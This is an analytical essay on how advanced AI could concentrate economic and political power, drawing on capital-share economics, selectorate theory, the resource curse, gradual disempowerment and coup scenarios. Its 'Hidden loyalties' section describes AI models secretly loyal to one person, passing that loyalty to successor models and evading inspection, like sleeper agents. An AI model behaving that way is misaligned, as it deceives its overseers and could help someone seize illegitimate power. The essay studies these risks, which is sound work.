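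Progress on Epoch's index does not show the feedback taking over. The pace nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, at roughly the same time. Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced at a steady rate. This is not conclusive, because an index point may not represent the same amount of real ability at every level. Development could also become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, according to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The model compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. In this model, progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

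Even a feedback loop that passed the threshold could stall. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because repetition and waste increase as developers add agents and computing power to a problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one part to a hundredth and cannot improve the other, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further progress on the first part saves almost nothing. Experiments, data, chips and human judgement could all limit progress in the same way.

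A leading company's AI could also score highest on every coding test without giving the company much new power over anyone else. Companies can easily check whether a program runs faster, so AI may get much better at optimising programs without getting much better at running a business or managing an election campaign.

### When AI replaces paid work

The owners of AI could gain a lasting advantage even if no single company stays ahead. Economists divide a country's income between labour, which earns wages, and capital, which includes everything else used in production, from scissors to data centres. In rich countries, capital has historically received 20–40% of that income. If AI and robots could do most paid work, capital's share might become much larger, and the people who already own capital would receive most of the increase.

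Whether the share rises depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, because each machine still needs a person to run it, the elasticity is 0.5.

A low elasticity protects workers when capital accumulates. A workshop with one carpenter gains a great deal from the first hammer and very little from the tenth, so hammers become less valuable as they multiply, while people to swing them become more valuable. With a high elasticity, the extra machines remain useful without extra people. In a standard model with constant elasticity σ, when capital per worker grows by a factor of k, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of

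k^((σ − 1) / σ)

If capital starts with 30% of income, its share changes as follows:

| Capital per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Doubled | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| A hundred times as much | 0.4% | 30% | 81% |

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI will move the world from the left side of this table to the right. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution intervene. They think he was wrong about the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the American economy, so capital accumulation by the rich has tended to raise other people's wages. But they think advanced AI and robots will eventually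 substitute for labour well enough to remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Some of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot easily buy shares in them.

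Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and after thirty years the first family is about eight times as rich. Today a talented child of the second family might overtake the first by working or founding a company, but that would not be possible in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel expect that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the transition occurred, or to whichever of their heirs saved the most. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have caught up mainly by putting underused workers to work with imported machinery.

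With AI, money might also buy more than it does now. Rich people often struggle to hire the best talent, which is rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and sometimes unavailable at any price. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and gave it generous funding, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. If the best engineer were an AI model, anyone with enough chips could run thousands of copies, and a small company with brilliant engineers would be less of a threat to a better-funded one. For now, AI also has the opposite effect, since it lets small teams do work that used to require many employees.

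Critics of Trammell and Patel mostly accept that capital's share of income could rise, but dispute how far. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) mainly argues that a rise from 30% to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. Workers' share would fall to nearly nothing only if people had no comparative advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. For capital to keep growing, investors would have to keep earning enough from new machines, however many already existed. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% a year for delaying their spending, new machines have to return more than 33% a year indefinitely. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding to the stock of machines and workers keep some share of income.

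People might also go on paying for human work because a human does it, as they do with concerts. Trammell took up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with an example in which a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give this person ten times as much satisfaction as human work. But K can grow, while L cannot because the number of people is limited. If L is 1 and prices reflect the value of the last unit, human work receives about half of all spending when K is 5, and about 99% when K is 10. By then the person has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

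Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Some things that people don't provide, such as unspoilt beaches, will stay scarce too, and governments could keep increasing their spending on weapons to stay ahead of each other. Watching a human performer also takes time that people could spend on something machines do better. Wages could still rise if total income grows faster than labour's share shrinks, so workers could be comfortable while owning very little of the world's wealth.

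Expert opinion varies widely. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which machines become so abundant that they are free, like air, and capital's share of income falls to zero. The economists' forecasts in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) include a more ordinary outcome, with annual growth of 3.5%, roughly 10 million fewer American jobs, and 80% of wealth held by the richest tenth. Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only about 5% of the variation in the forecasts, so the economists evidently disagreed much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

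Governments could redistribute the gains, but investors can move capital abroad far more easily than workers can move. Trammell and Patel therefore think that only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces objects that such a tax would hurt workers during the long transition in which wages still matter. Savers who earned less after tax would invest in fewer machines, so workers would produce and earn less. Coordination between countries would not prevent this, because investors who could not move their money abroad could still save less of it.

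Large owners also have a reason to protect their companies from competition. Suppose AI companies could raise their prices enough to collect an extra $100 billion a year. Someone who owns 0.1% of their shares and makes a millionth of all AI purchases would gain $100 million and pay $100,000, while a household without shares would pay more and gain nothing. Higher prices also drive some customers away, so customers as a group lose more than owners gain. Even so, a person whose share of the profits is much larger than their share of the purchases comes out ahead. If everyone's two shares were equal, nobody would benefit from the higher prices. Because ownership is so unequal now, the largest shareholders have good reason to support rules that keep new rivals out.

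### Keeping the best model inside the company

If a company sells access to its best model, its competitors can use it too. A developer whose AI was so far ahead that no one else could build a substitute might therefore keep it for its own staff indefinitely, as Cotra fears.

Such a company could also gain power by selling its AI. Cotra expects people to rely increasingly on AI for protection from AI. Software firms already need it to find flaws before attackers do, and auditors may need it to detect automated fraud. If one company's AI were far better than all others, the police and armed forces might be able to defend themselves adequately against it only by using that company's products. They would then find it hard to refuse the company's terms, and might be unable to tell whether the products served them or the company.

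Holding a model back is expensive, though. If a company could earn $10 billion a year by selling a new model, keeping it for internal use makes financial sense only if that use is worth more. Its rivals would keep selling their models and spending the proceeds on chips. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* emphasises that AI companies have strong incentives to see their systems adopted across the economy. Companies that depend on customers and investors to pay for the next round of chips probably can't afford to withhold their best model for long.

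That restraint weakens as a lead grows. A company that is one month ahead gains little from secrecy, because customers will soon find an equally good model elsewhere. If a company were so far ahead that its AI could design profitable drugs or trade more successfully than any bank, it could earn money from the model without selling access. Internal use is therefore more likely to prolong a large lead than to create one.

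### When a lead would last

A lead in research would last only if the feedback stayed above the self-sustaining threshold long enough to extend beyond a few easily tested skills, and if rivals couldn't start the same process soon afterwards. Rivals could start it if the leader's researchers moved to other companies, if published work revealed the important methods, or if their main obstacle was a shortage of chips and they had the money to buy more. The leader would be much more secure if it also controlled most of the available computing power, or if a government stopped its rivals from buying any.

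A short lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it to acquire something that rivals could not take back by catching up. Patents, new weapons, ownership of other companies and long contracts for computing power could all serve this purpose. A company three months ahead can sign contracts and buy shares in that time, but it probably cannot build a chip factory. The assets it can acquire fastest are mostly legal claims, which are worth something only as long as courts enforce them and legislatures do not override them. Weapons depend less on other people's consent, but they take longer to build in secret and in useful numbers.

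An advantage based on ownership would require machines to replace labour easily, investment to stay profitable as the stock of machines grew, and owners to keep reinvesting without losing much of their wealth to taxes or to heirs who spend it. It would not require any single company to stay ahead. A family with shares in all the leading developers would collect its income whichever of them had the best model, so frequent changes at the top of Epoch's index would do little to reduce the family's advantage over people who own nothing.

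## What holds rulers back when they no longer need people's work

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern many. He reasoned that because the governed are always physically stronger, rulers have only opinion to support them. This was true of even the worst tyrants. A sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers who forced those subjects to obey.

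Hume used "opinion" to mean, above all, people's beliefs that their government serves the general interest and has a right to rule. He thought fear could only be secondary, because a tyrant whom nobody already obeyed would be a single man whose "bodily force can reach but a small way". That was true of every ruler in Hume's time, but it may not stay true. A ruler who could direct ten thousand armed machines without anyone's help could use force over a wide area even if nobody obeyed.

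Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, makes the same point about modern states, quoting Hume. A state has needed enough soldiers and police who are willing to use force for it, enough officials willing to run it, and enough taxpayers willing to fund it. Ball, who stresses that his views are his own and not OpenAI's, thinks AI may let states do without much of this cooperation. People could then keep voting for representatives and still lose their influence.

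These people could hold rulers back because the state needed their work and they were able to refuse it. Slave owners depended completely on the work of slaves but gave them no say, because they could punish refusal so brutally. AI could therefore remove this restraint either by doing the work itself or by making it harder for people to refuse. For example, surveillance could let the police arrest the organisers of a strike before it starts.

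### The supporting coalition

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) turned the idea that rulers need support into a mathematical model, known as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The supporting coalition, which they call the winning coalition, is the smallest part of the selectorate that can keep the leader in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many voters the leader needs. In a dictatorship, the coalition may be a few generals and party officials.

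A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which benefit only the people she chooses. Suppose she has 60 to spend. It will buy clean water for the whole country, worth 5 to each person, or she can divide it equally among a coalition of W people. The members prefer the water if

60 / W < 5, which means W > 12

| Members of the coalition | Each member's share of the 60 | Value of the water to each | What members prefer |
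|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | The money |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | The water |

In a country of 1,000 people, the water is worth 5,000 in total. A leader with a coalition of ten will still hand out the money, because each member then gets 6 instead of 5. The other 990 people go without water, but she doesn't need their support to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a similar example with $1,000 and a public good worth $20 to each person, in which coalition members get more from the cash only if there are fewer than 50 of them.

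The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal to a leader who keeps most of the money. A general who helps a challenger to power can't be sure that the new leader will keep him on. If the new leader picks W long-term supporters from a selectorate of S people, the general's chance of being one of them is W/S. Suppose the current leader pays each of her ten supporters z a year, the challenger offers 6 in his first year, and whoever rules after that pays z. If the general values each year's income at 90% of the year before, staying is worth 10z to him in total. He stays if

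10z ≥ 6 + 9z × W/S

With a selectorate of 20, W/S is a half, and the leader can keep a supporter loyal for about 1.1 a year. With a selectorate of 1,000, she can do so for about 0.6. Paying all ten supporters then takes roughly 6 of her 60, leaving her 54. The full model also includes public goods and personal loyalties, but this simpler version shows that a leader can pay supporters less when they are easier to replace. If AI made running an army so simple that almost anyone could do it, a ruler would have more candidates for each post and could pay whoever held it less.

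The statistical evidence for the theory is mixed. Its originators tested it on data from many countries in a 2003 book, but Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the tests. The measure of coalition size comes from the same data as common measures of democracy and is closely correlated with them, but the book's method attributed everything they have in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of the 70 results they rechecked lost statistical significance and another five reversed direction. For example, the book estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, and the corrected estimate is less than a quarter of that. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but still held that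 coalition size predicts who gets public and private goods.

If democracies treat people well only because their leaders need large coalitions, that good treatment should end if AI lets leaders rely on smaller ones. If habits and beliefs also play a part, some of it could last longer.

Comparing districts within one country avoids part of the problem, because they all have the same national government. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts by the size of the coalition the president needed in each. Districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and new roads, while those with large coalitions got better health care and more homes with electricity. This fits the theory, although it is debatable whether a road is a private good.

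The theory is harder to apply to dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the theory's main concepts are in countries where no formal rules govern who takes power next. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a ruler in such a country depends on ten people or two hundred, and the ruler may not know either.

### How AI could shrink the coalition

Suppose the leader in the example needs twenty people: ten army commanders, six tax officials and four police chiefs. Each would get only 3 if she split the money among them, so they all prefer clean water. AI then takes over enough of the work that she no longer needs seven of the commanders and three of the tax officials. The ten people she still needs would get 6 each from the money, so she can cancel the water without losing their support. Everyone wants the same things as before, but she no longer needs the support of ten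 of the people who wanted water.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how soldiers and police restrain a government today. They may overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints. Judges and officials have similar discretion when they interpret and apply the law, and they would lose it if AI systems did this work.

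Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't build up rival centres of power or challenge orders out of conviction. A developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious soldier might. But an army contains thousands of people who may judge an order differently, while copies of one model will tend to obey or refuse together, and whoever trains the model decides which. A model's refusals can therefore restrain a ruler only if the ruler can't have the model retrained or replaced with a more obedient one.

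A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends on new people who could also refuse, such as the engineers who maintain the machines and the companies that supply chips and computing power. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a government that rents its AI might have to take their wishes very seriously. But a handful of executives is a small coalition, which in the example would rather divide the 60 among its members than give everyone water. Their power to refuse would therefore protect their own interests much better than the public's.

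Cheaper production gives more reason for hope. If AI cut the cost of clean water from 60 to 6, each member of a coalition of ten would give up only 0.6 for something worth 5 to them. The turning point would fall from 12 people to 1.2, so even two supporters would choose the water. A ruler with hardly any supporters might then provide clean water, medicine and electricity to everyone, simply because the supporters want these things too and they cost so little. A free press is different because it already costs little to allow. Its drawback for a ruler is mostly political, since newspapers help opponents organise.

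Rulers' willingness to share power also depends on what they fear. In the theory Smith (2022) describes, leaders who worry mostly about a popular uprising widen their coalitions and make their countries more democratic, while leaders who worry mostly about a coup shrink their coalitions. If AI surveillance and policing made uprisings nearly hopeless, coups would be the main danger left, and a ruler would have less reason to share power with the public.

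### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource, can neglect their people because they don't depend on taxing them. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that live on income from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people. They call this the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

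According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Technology companies, for instance, have offered programmers free meals and laundry because good programmers were scarce and could leave. Governments have a similar financial reason to pay for schools. Parents may well still want human teachers when AI can teach, but a government that no longer taxed its people's work would have less reason to pay those teachers.

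Drago and Laine expect AI to give rulers a stronger incentive to neglect their people than oil does. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to manage the income and staff the army and the ministries. AI would keep improving and could replace those people too. Competition between countries could strengthen the incentive, because a government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't.

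Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a similar share elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. Norway shows the weakness of this test, since a country can depend heavily on one source of income and still be governed well.

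*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a broader process. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because economies, states and cultures can't run without human work and thought. For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If firms replaced most workers with AI, people would lose the wages that make them important as customers. Unless people had another source of money, firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

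Governments could come to rely on AI instead of people without anyone planning it. A ministry might start using AI to draft regulations because it is faster than the staff. The armed forces might automate because a rival country has done so. An official who insisted on keeping people in charge would get worse results than colleagues who didn't, and might lose the job to one of them. After enough of these steps, politicians would be voting on laws they could not assess without asking another AI system. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice the change because the economy could be growing quickly and public services improving.

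If AI destroyed wages, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would make the state responsible for looking after people just as it was losing its own reasons to do so.

The two accounts agree about many of the incentives but differ about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to keep running the most powerful companies and states, at least for a while, but to lose their reason to share what they own. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the people at the top could lose control too. A president who relied on AI for every judgement might decide very little. In the most extreme version, no group of people would decide anything important, so the result would not count as concentration of power as defined here. Someone could also seize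 power deliberately, and either of these processes could make that easier.

They also disagree about how far democracy would help. Drago and Laine think that a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse, and that good institutions can share out the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less and less as AI systems did more of the government's work and voters found its decisions harder to understand.

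Both accounts depend on how much work AI replaces. A government that got 30% of its revenue from AI companies would still need the other 70%, as well as police who turn up for work. The incentives to neglect people would be strongest if AI could do nearly everything, including physical work, which will take longer to automate than office work. People in any essential jobs that remain may even become more powerful, because a strike by a few electricians could shut down a data centre that does the work of thousands of people.

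### Oil income and democracy

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) explains why income from oil could make rulers more repressive. Freedoms such as a free press and the right to hold meetings make people more productive, which increases tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolution. If abolishing these freedoms cost a ruler 20 in lost taxes, a ruler whose whole income is 100 in taxes would lose 20% of it, while one who also receives 400 from oil would lose only 4%.

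They tested this on data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their measure of freedom combined civil liberties, the numbers of radios and strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They looked at how freedom changed over five years in countries where riots, demonstrations and similar events had become more common. Extra oil income or foreign aid worth 10% of the economy was associated with a fall in freedom of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the countries with the smallest coalitions, but had no significant effect in those with the largest.

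A second test used data on political institutions from 1962 to 1999. In countries with fairly small coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil exports worth 10% of the economy were associated with a small reduction in coalition size, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Foreign aid was sometimes associated with greater democracy, in countries where unrest was growing and the coalition was already fairly large.

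The study supports a link between oil and repression better than it supports the theory meant to explain that link. The theory predicts that extra income should make little difference where unrest is falling, because rulers there have less to fear. In the main test, oil and aid taken together had no significant effect on freedom in those countries, but the estimate for oil alone was at least as large as where unrest was growing. Bad government can also weaken the rest of an economy, which makes oil exports a larger share of it. The study adjusts for average income, which only partly solves this problem.

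Rulers with similar incomes from oil have also treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children died young in 1971 and only 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the number fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

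Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on their people when they fear a revolt, as the sultan of Oman did. This can be true even if oil also makes rulers more repressive. A ruler with plenty of unearned income can pay for hospitals, which keep people contented without helping them to organise, and ban free newspapers, which would help them to organise. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long once a state had advanced AI, because the state could detect most threats early and put down an uprising with cheap drones. Without that fear, it could stop paying for hospitals.

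Norway is the best counterexample to the idea that unearned income ruins governments. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and remains a democracy. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It already had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a press that scrutinized the government. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

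This is encouraging for the early years of an AI economy. Much of the income from AI is likely to go first to American companies, and the United States was a democracy long before it had AI. The United States may therefore turn out more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea.

But Norway's experience covers only part of what AI might do. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government has always had reason to care whether Norwegians were working and paying taxes. Oil also can't replace soldiers, police officers and civil servants. A Norwegian prime minister who tried to cancel an election would have needed their help, and any of them could have refused. Norway shows that a good democracy can survive when the state depends less on its taxpayers, but there is no example yet of a country where the state hardly needs anyone.

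### People who have rights without economic power

Pensioners are a difficult case for the claim that governments look after people only because they need people's work. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, and they can't go on strike or serve in the army. Governments still pay their pensions, and politicians compete for their votes. Drago and Laine can explain this, because votes come under the second of the two reasons they give for why governments look after people. If votes are enough to protect pensioners, they might also protect everyone else after AI has taken their jobs.

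However, pensioners have allies who do work. Workers expect to retire, many have elderly parents, and they pay most of the taxes that fund pensions. If a government stopped paying pensions, those workers could strike. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, but there would be no workers who could strike for them. Their votes could protect them only if a government that lost an election left office, and it has a much stronger reason to leave if its own police would refuse to keep it in power.

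Democracies have also given rights to people whose cooperation they already had. In 1971, Swiss men voted to let women vote in national elections. The economy had relied on women's work for generations while they couldn't vote, and the men were not facing a revolution. Many countries also protect severely disabled people who will never be able to work. Economic need can't fully explain these decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended political rights and built schools partly because they needed motivated soldiers and educated workers. Such needs probably explain some extensions of rights but not others.

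Swiss men's decision looks more like a result of what Hume called opinion, since enough of them came to believe that women had a right to vote. Such beliefs could also restrain the people who control AI, who may have grown up in democracies and may not want to live in any other kind of country. A sultan had to keep the loyalty of thousands of mamluks, who could bring him down if they changed their minds. But if machines replaced the mamluks, only the beliefs of the few people in control would count, and everyone else would have to hope that those people's successors held the same beliefs.

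While people still have economic power, they could use it to make their rights more secure. Voters could, for instance, demand a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays every citizen an income. A later government could try to seize the fund, so its protection would depend on courts and officials willing and able to stop that government. Norway already had such courts and officials when it found oil. A country that waited until AI had replaced most of its workers would have to create them when its citizens had much less bargaining power.

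## Using control of AI to seize or abuse power

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs some soldiers or police to obey her and the rest to stay out of the way. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI could help with both. They think heads of government, military leaders and heads of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

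The AI they have in mind is far more capable than any that exists. It would be better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They describe three risk factors, and each changes different terms of the inequality for when misuse pays:

pG + (1 − p)F − c > B

p is again the chance of success, G is the value of success, F is the value of what is left after failure, c is the cost of the attempt, and B is the value of restraint.

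### AI that obeys one leader

A robot army could end up obeying one person even if nobody planned a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads military officials to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

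In a second scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Some of the engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity, and they win. The system will therefore follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, and some of what it does could later help someone prepare a coup.

The leaders in these stories have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, such as getting their policies carried out or their products built. This makes a would-be dictator hard to tell apart from an impatient manager, and the leader may not have decided whether to seize power. Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider it only once they saw a clear opportunity.

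Obedient AI, like any machine that replaces human helpers, lowers c and may raise p. It can also raise G. Forethought expects that a successful coup leader could then replace even close allies with AI, and might stay in power indefinitely. For the official considered earlier, with p = 0.2, F = −20, c = 10 and B = 0, an attempt was worth −6 when G was 100. If G rises to 150 because the winner no longer has to share power, the attempt is worth +4, even though p and c are unchanged.

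People who help a leader seize power should worry that AI could later replace them. A general, for example, has no good reason to expect a lasting reward from a ruler who could soon replace every general with a machine. A leader who still needs a few human helpers might therefore find them harder to recruit, so a half-automated army could be safer in this respect than either a human one or a fully automated one. This protection fails if the helpers don't foresee that they could be replaced.

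Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. Governments and armed forces will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law, and outsiders will scrutinize what they buy. The worry is that a determined leader who already has great authority may obtain such loyal systems anyway.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving one person. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the greatest danger here, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. A chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Each generation would do the same to its successor until the armed forces bought weapons that ran on one of these models.

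Researchers have already built "sleeper agents" as a demonstration. These models hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Getting such a model past military inspectors would be much harder than building one. Forethought expects inspectors to test carefully, but doubts they would find a hidden loyalty if the company that built the model had technology well ahead of theirs.

Secrecy raises p, largely because it lets the plotter wait for a good moment. Suppose that the official's average chance of success, 20%, covers two kinds of situation. One time in five there is a crisis that distracts everybody, and the chance is 60%. The rest of the time it is 10%. An official whose helpers are people may have to act quickly, before one of them talks. An official with secretly loyal AI can wait for the crisis, when an attempt is worth

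0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−20) − 10 = 42

If the crisis never comes, the official doesn't act and loses nothing. The plan's expected value is therefore a fifth of 42, or 8.4, compared with −6 for acting at once.

This leaves out the chance that someone finds the hidden loyalty first. If discovery is as bad for the official as a failed coup, the plan stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 30%. Inspections that missed most hidden loyalties could therefore still deter a plotter, if discovery led to real punishment.

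### Exclusive access to decisive abilities

A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. Senior figures in a company or government project might restrict it to a handful of users for security reasons that sound sensible and might be sincere. In the extreme case Forethought describes, one person has millions of AI systems helping to plan a seizure of power.

Control of AI mainly raises p, because success depends on being stronger or quicker than the people who would resist. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A group with exclusive access to the AI might also design new weapons without human engineers who could report the work, which lowers c. The group might not need a coup in the usual sense, because the same AI could search a constitution for legal weaknesses or plan a propaganda campaign.

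Forethought estimates that if an AI system needed no more computation than a human brain, a leading project might run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Epoch AI's median estimates are that each leading developer used fewer than two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running billions of copies would take far more chips, or a great many copies on each chip.

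A temporary lead in AI may be more tempting to abuse than a permanent one, because whoever holds it has to decide whether to act before rivals catch up, perhaps within three months. Someone who expects to stay ahead for decades can wait, and may never act. Close competition between companies shrinks leads, which makes an attempt to seize power less likely to succeed, but it also gives whoever is briefly ahead a reason to hurry.

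The three risk factors also worsen one another. A company head with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's tools could find. A head of state with the same access could use it to work out which of the army's systems would assist a coup.

### Wealth and influence without a coup

Power could also gradually become concentrated in a few hands while elections continue but no longer decide anything important. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America in which the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe.

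Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could become self-reinforcing. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. If that makes it easier to replace more workers, they have more profit to spend on further influence. Hadshar likewise expects that people who gained power through AI would use their advantage to entrench themselves.

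Steps like these are attractive because failure does little harm to whoever attempts them. A company that fails to get a law changed loses its lobbyists' fees and can try again next year, whereas a coup leader who fails may go to prison. In the inequality, F is close to zero and c is small, so each step can be worth taking even if p is low.

Whether any one step counts as misuse is debatable. Lobbying is legal, and charities and trade unions do it too. Misuse is clearest when owners use AI to prevent people from contesting a decision at all, such as by hiding information they would need to object. That form of influence depends on how well AI can change people's minds, which researchers have now tested on a large scale.

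### An experiment on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with several kinds of human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each shift with the change after a neutral chat with ChatGPT.

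| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

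The expert human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the best could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments, none was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

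AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across all groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

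False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their conversation partner had made things up. Someone who used AI to spread lies would therefore lose little persuasive power, at least until a rival or a journalist exposed them.

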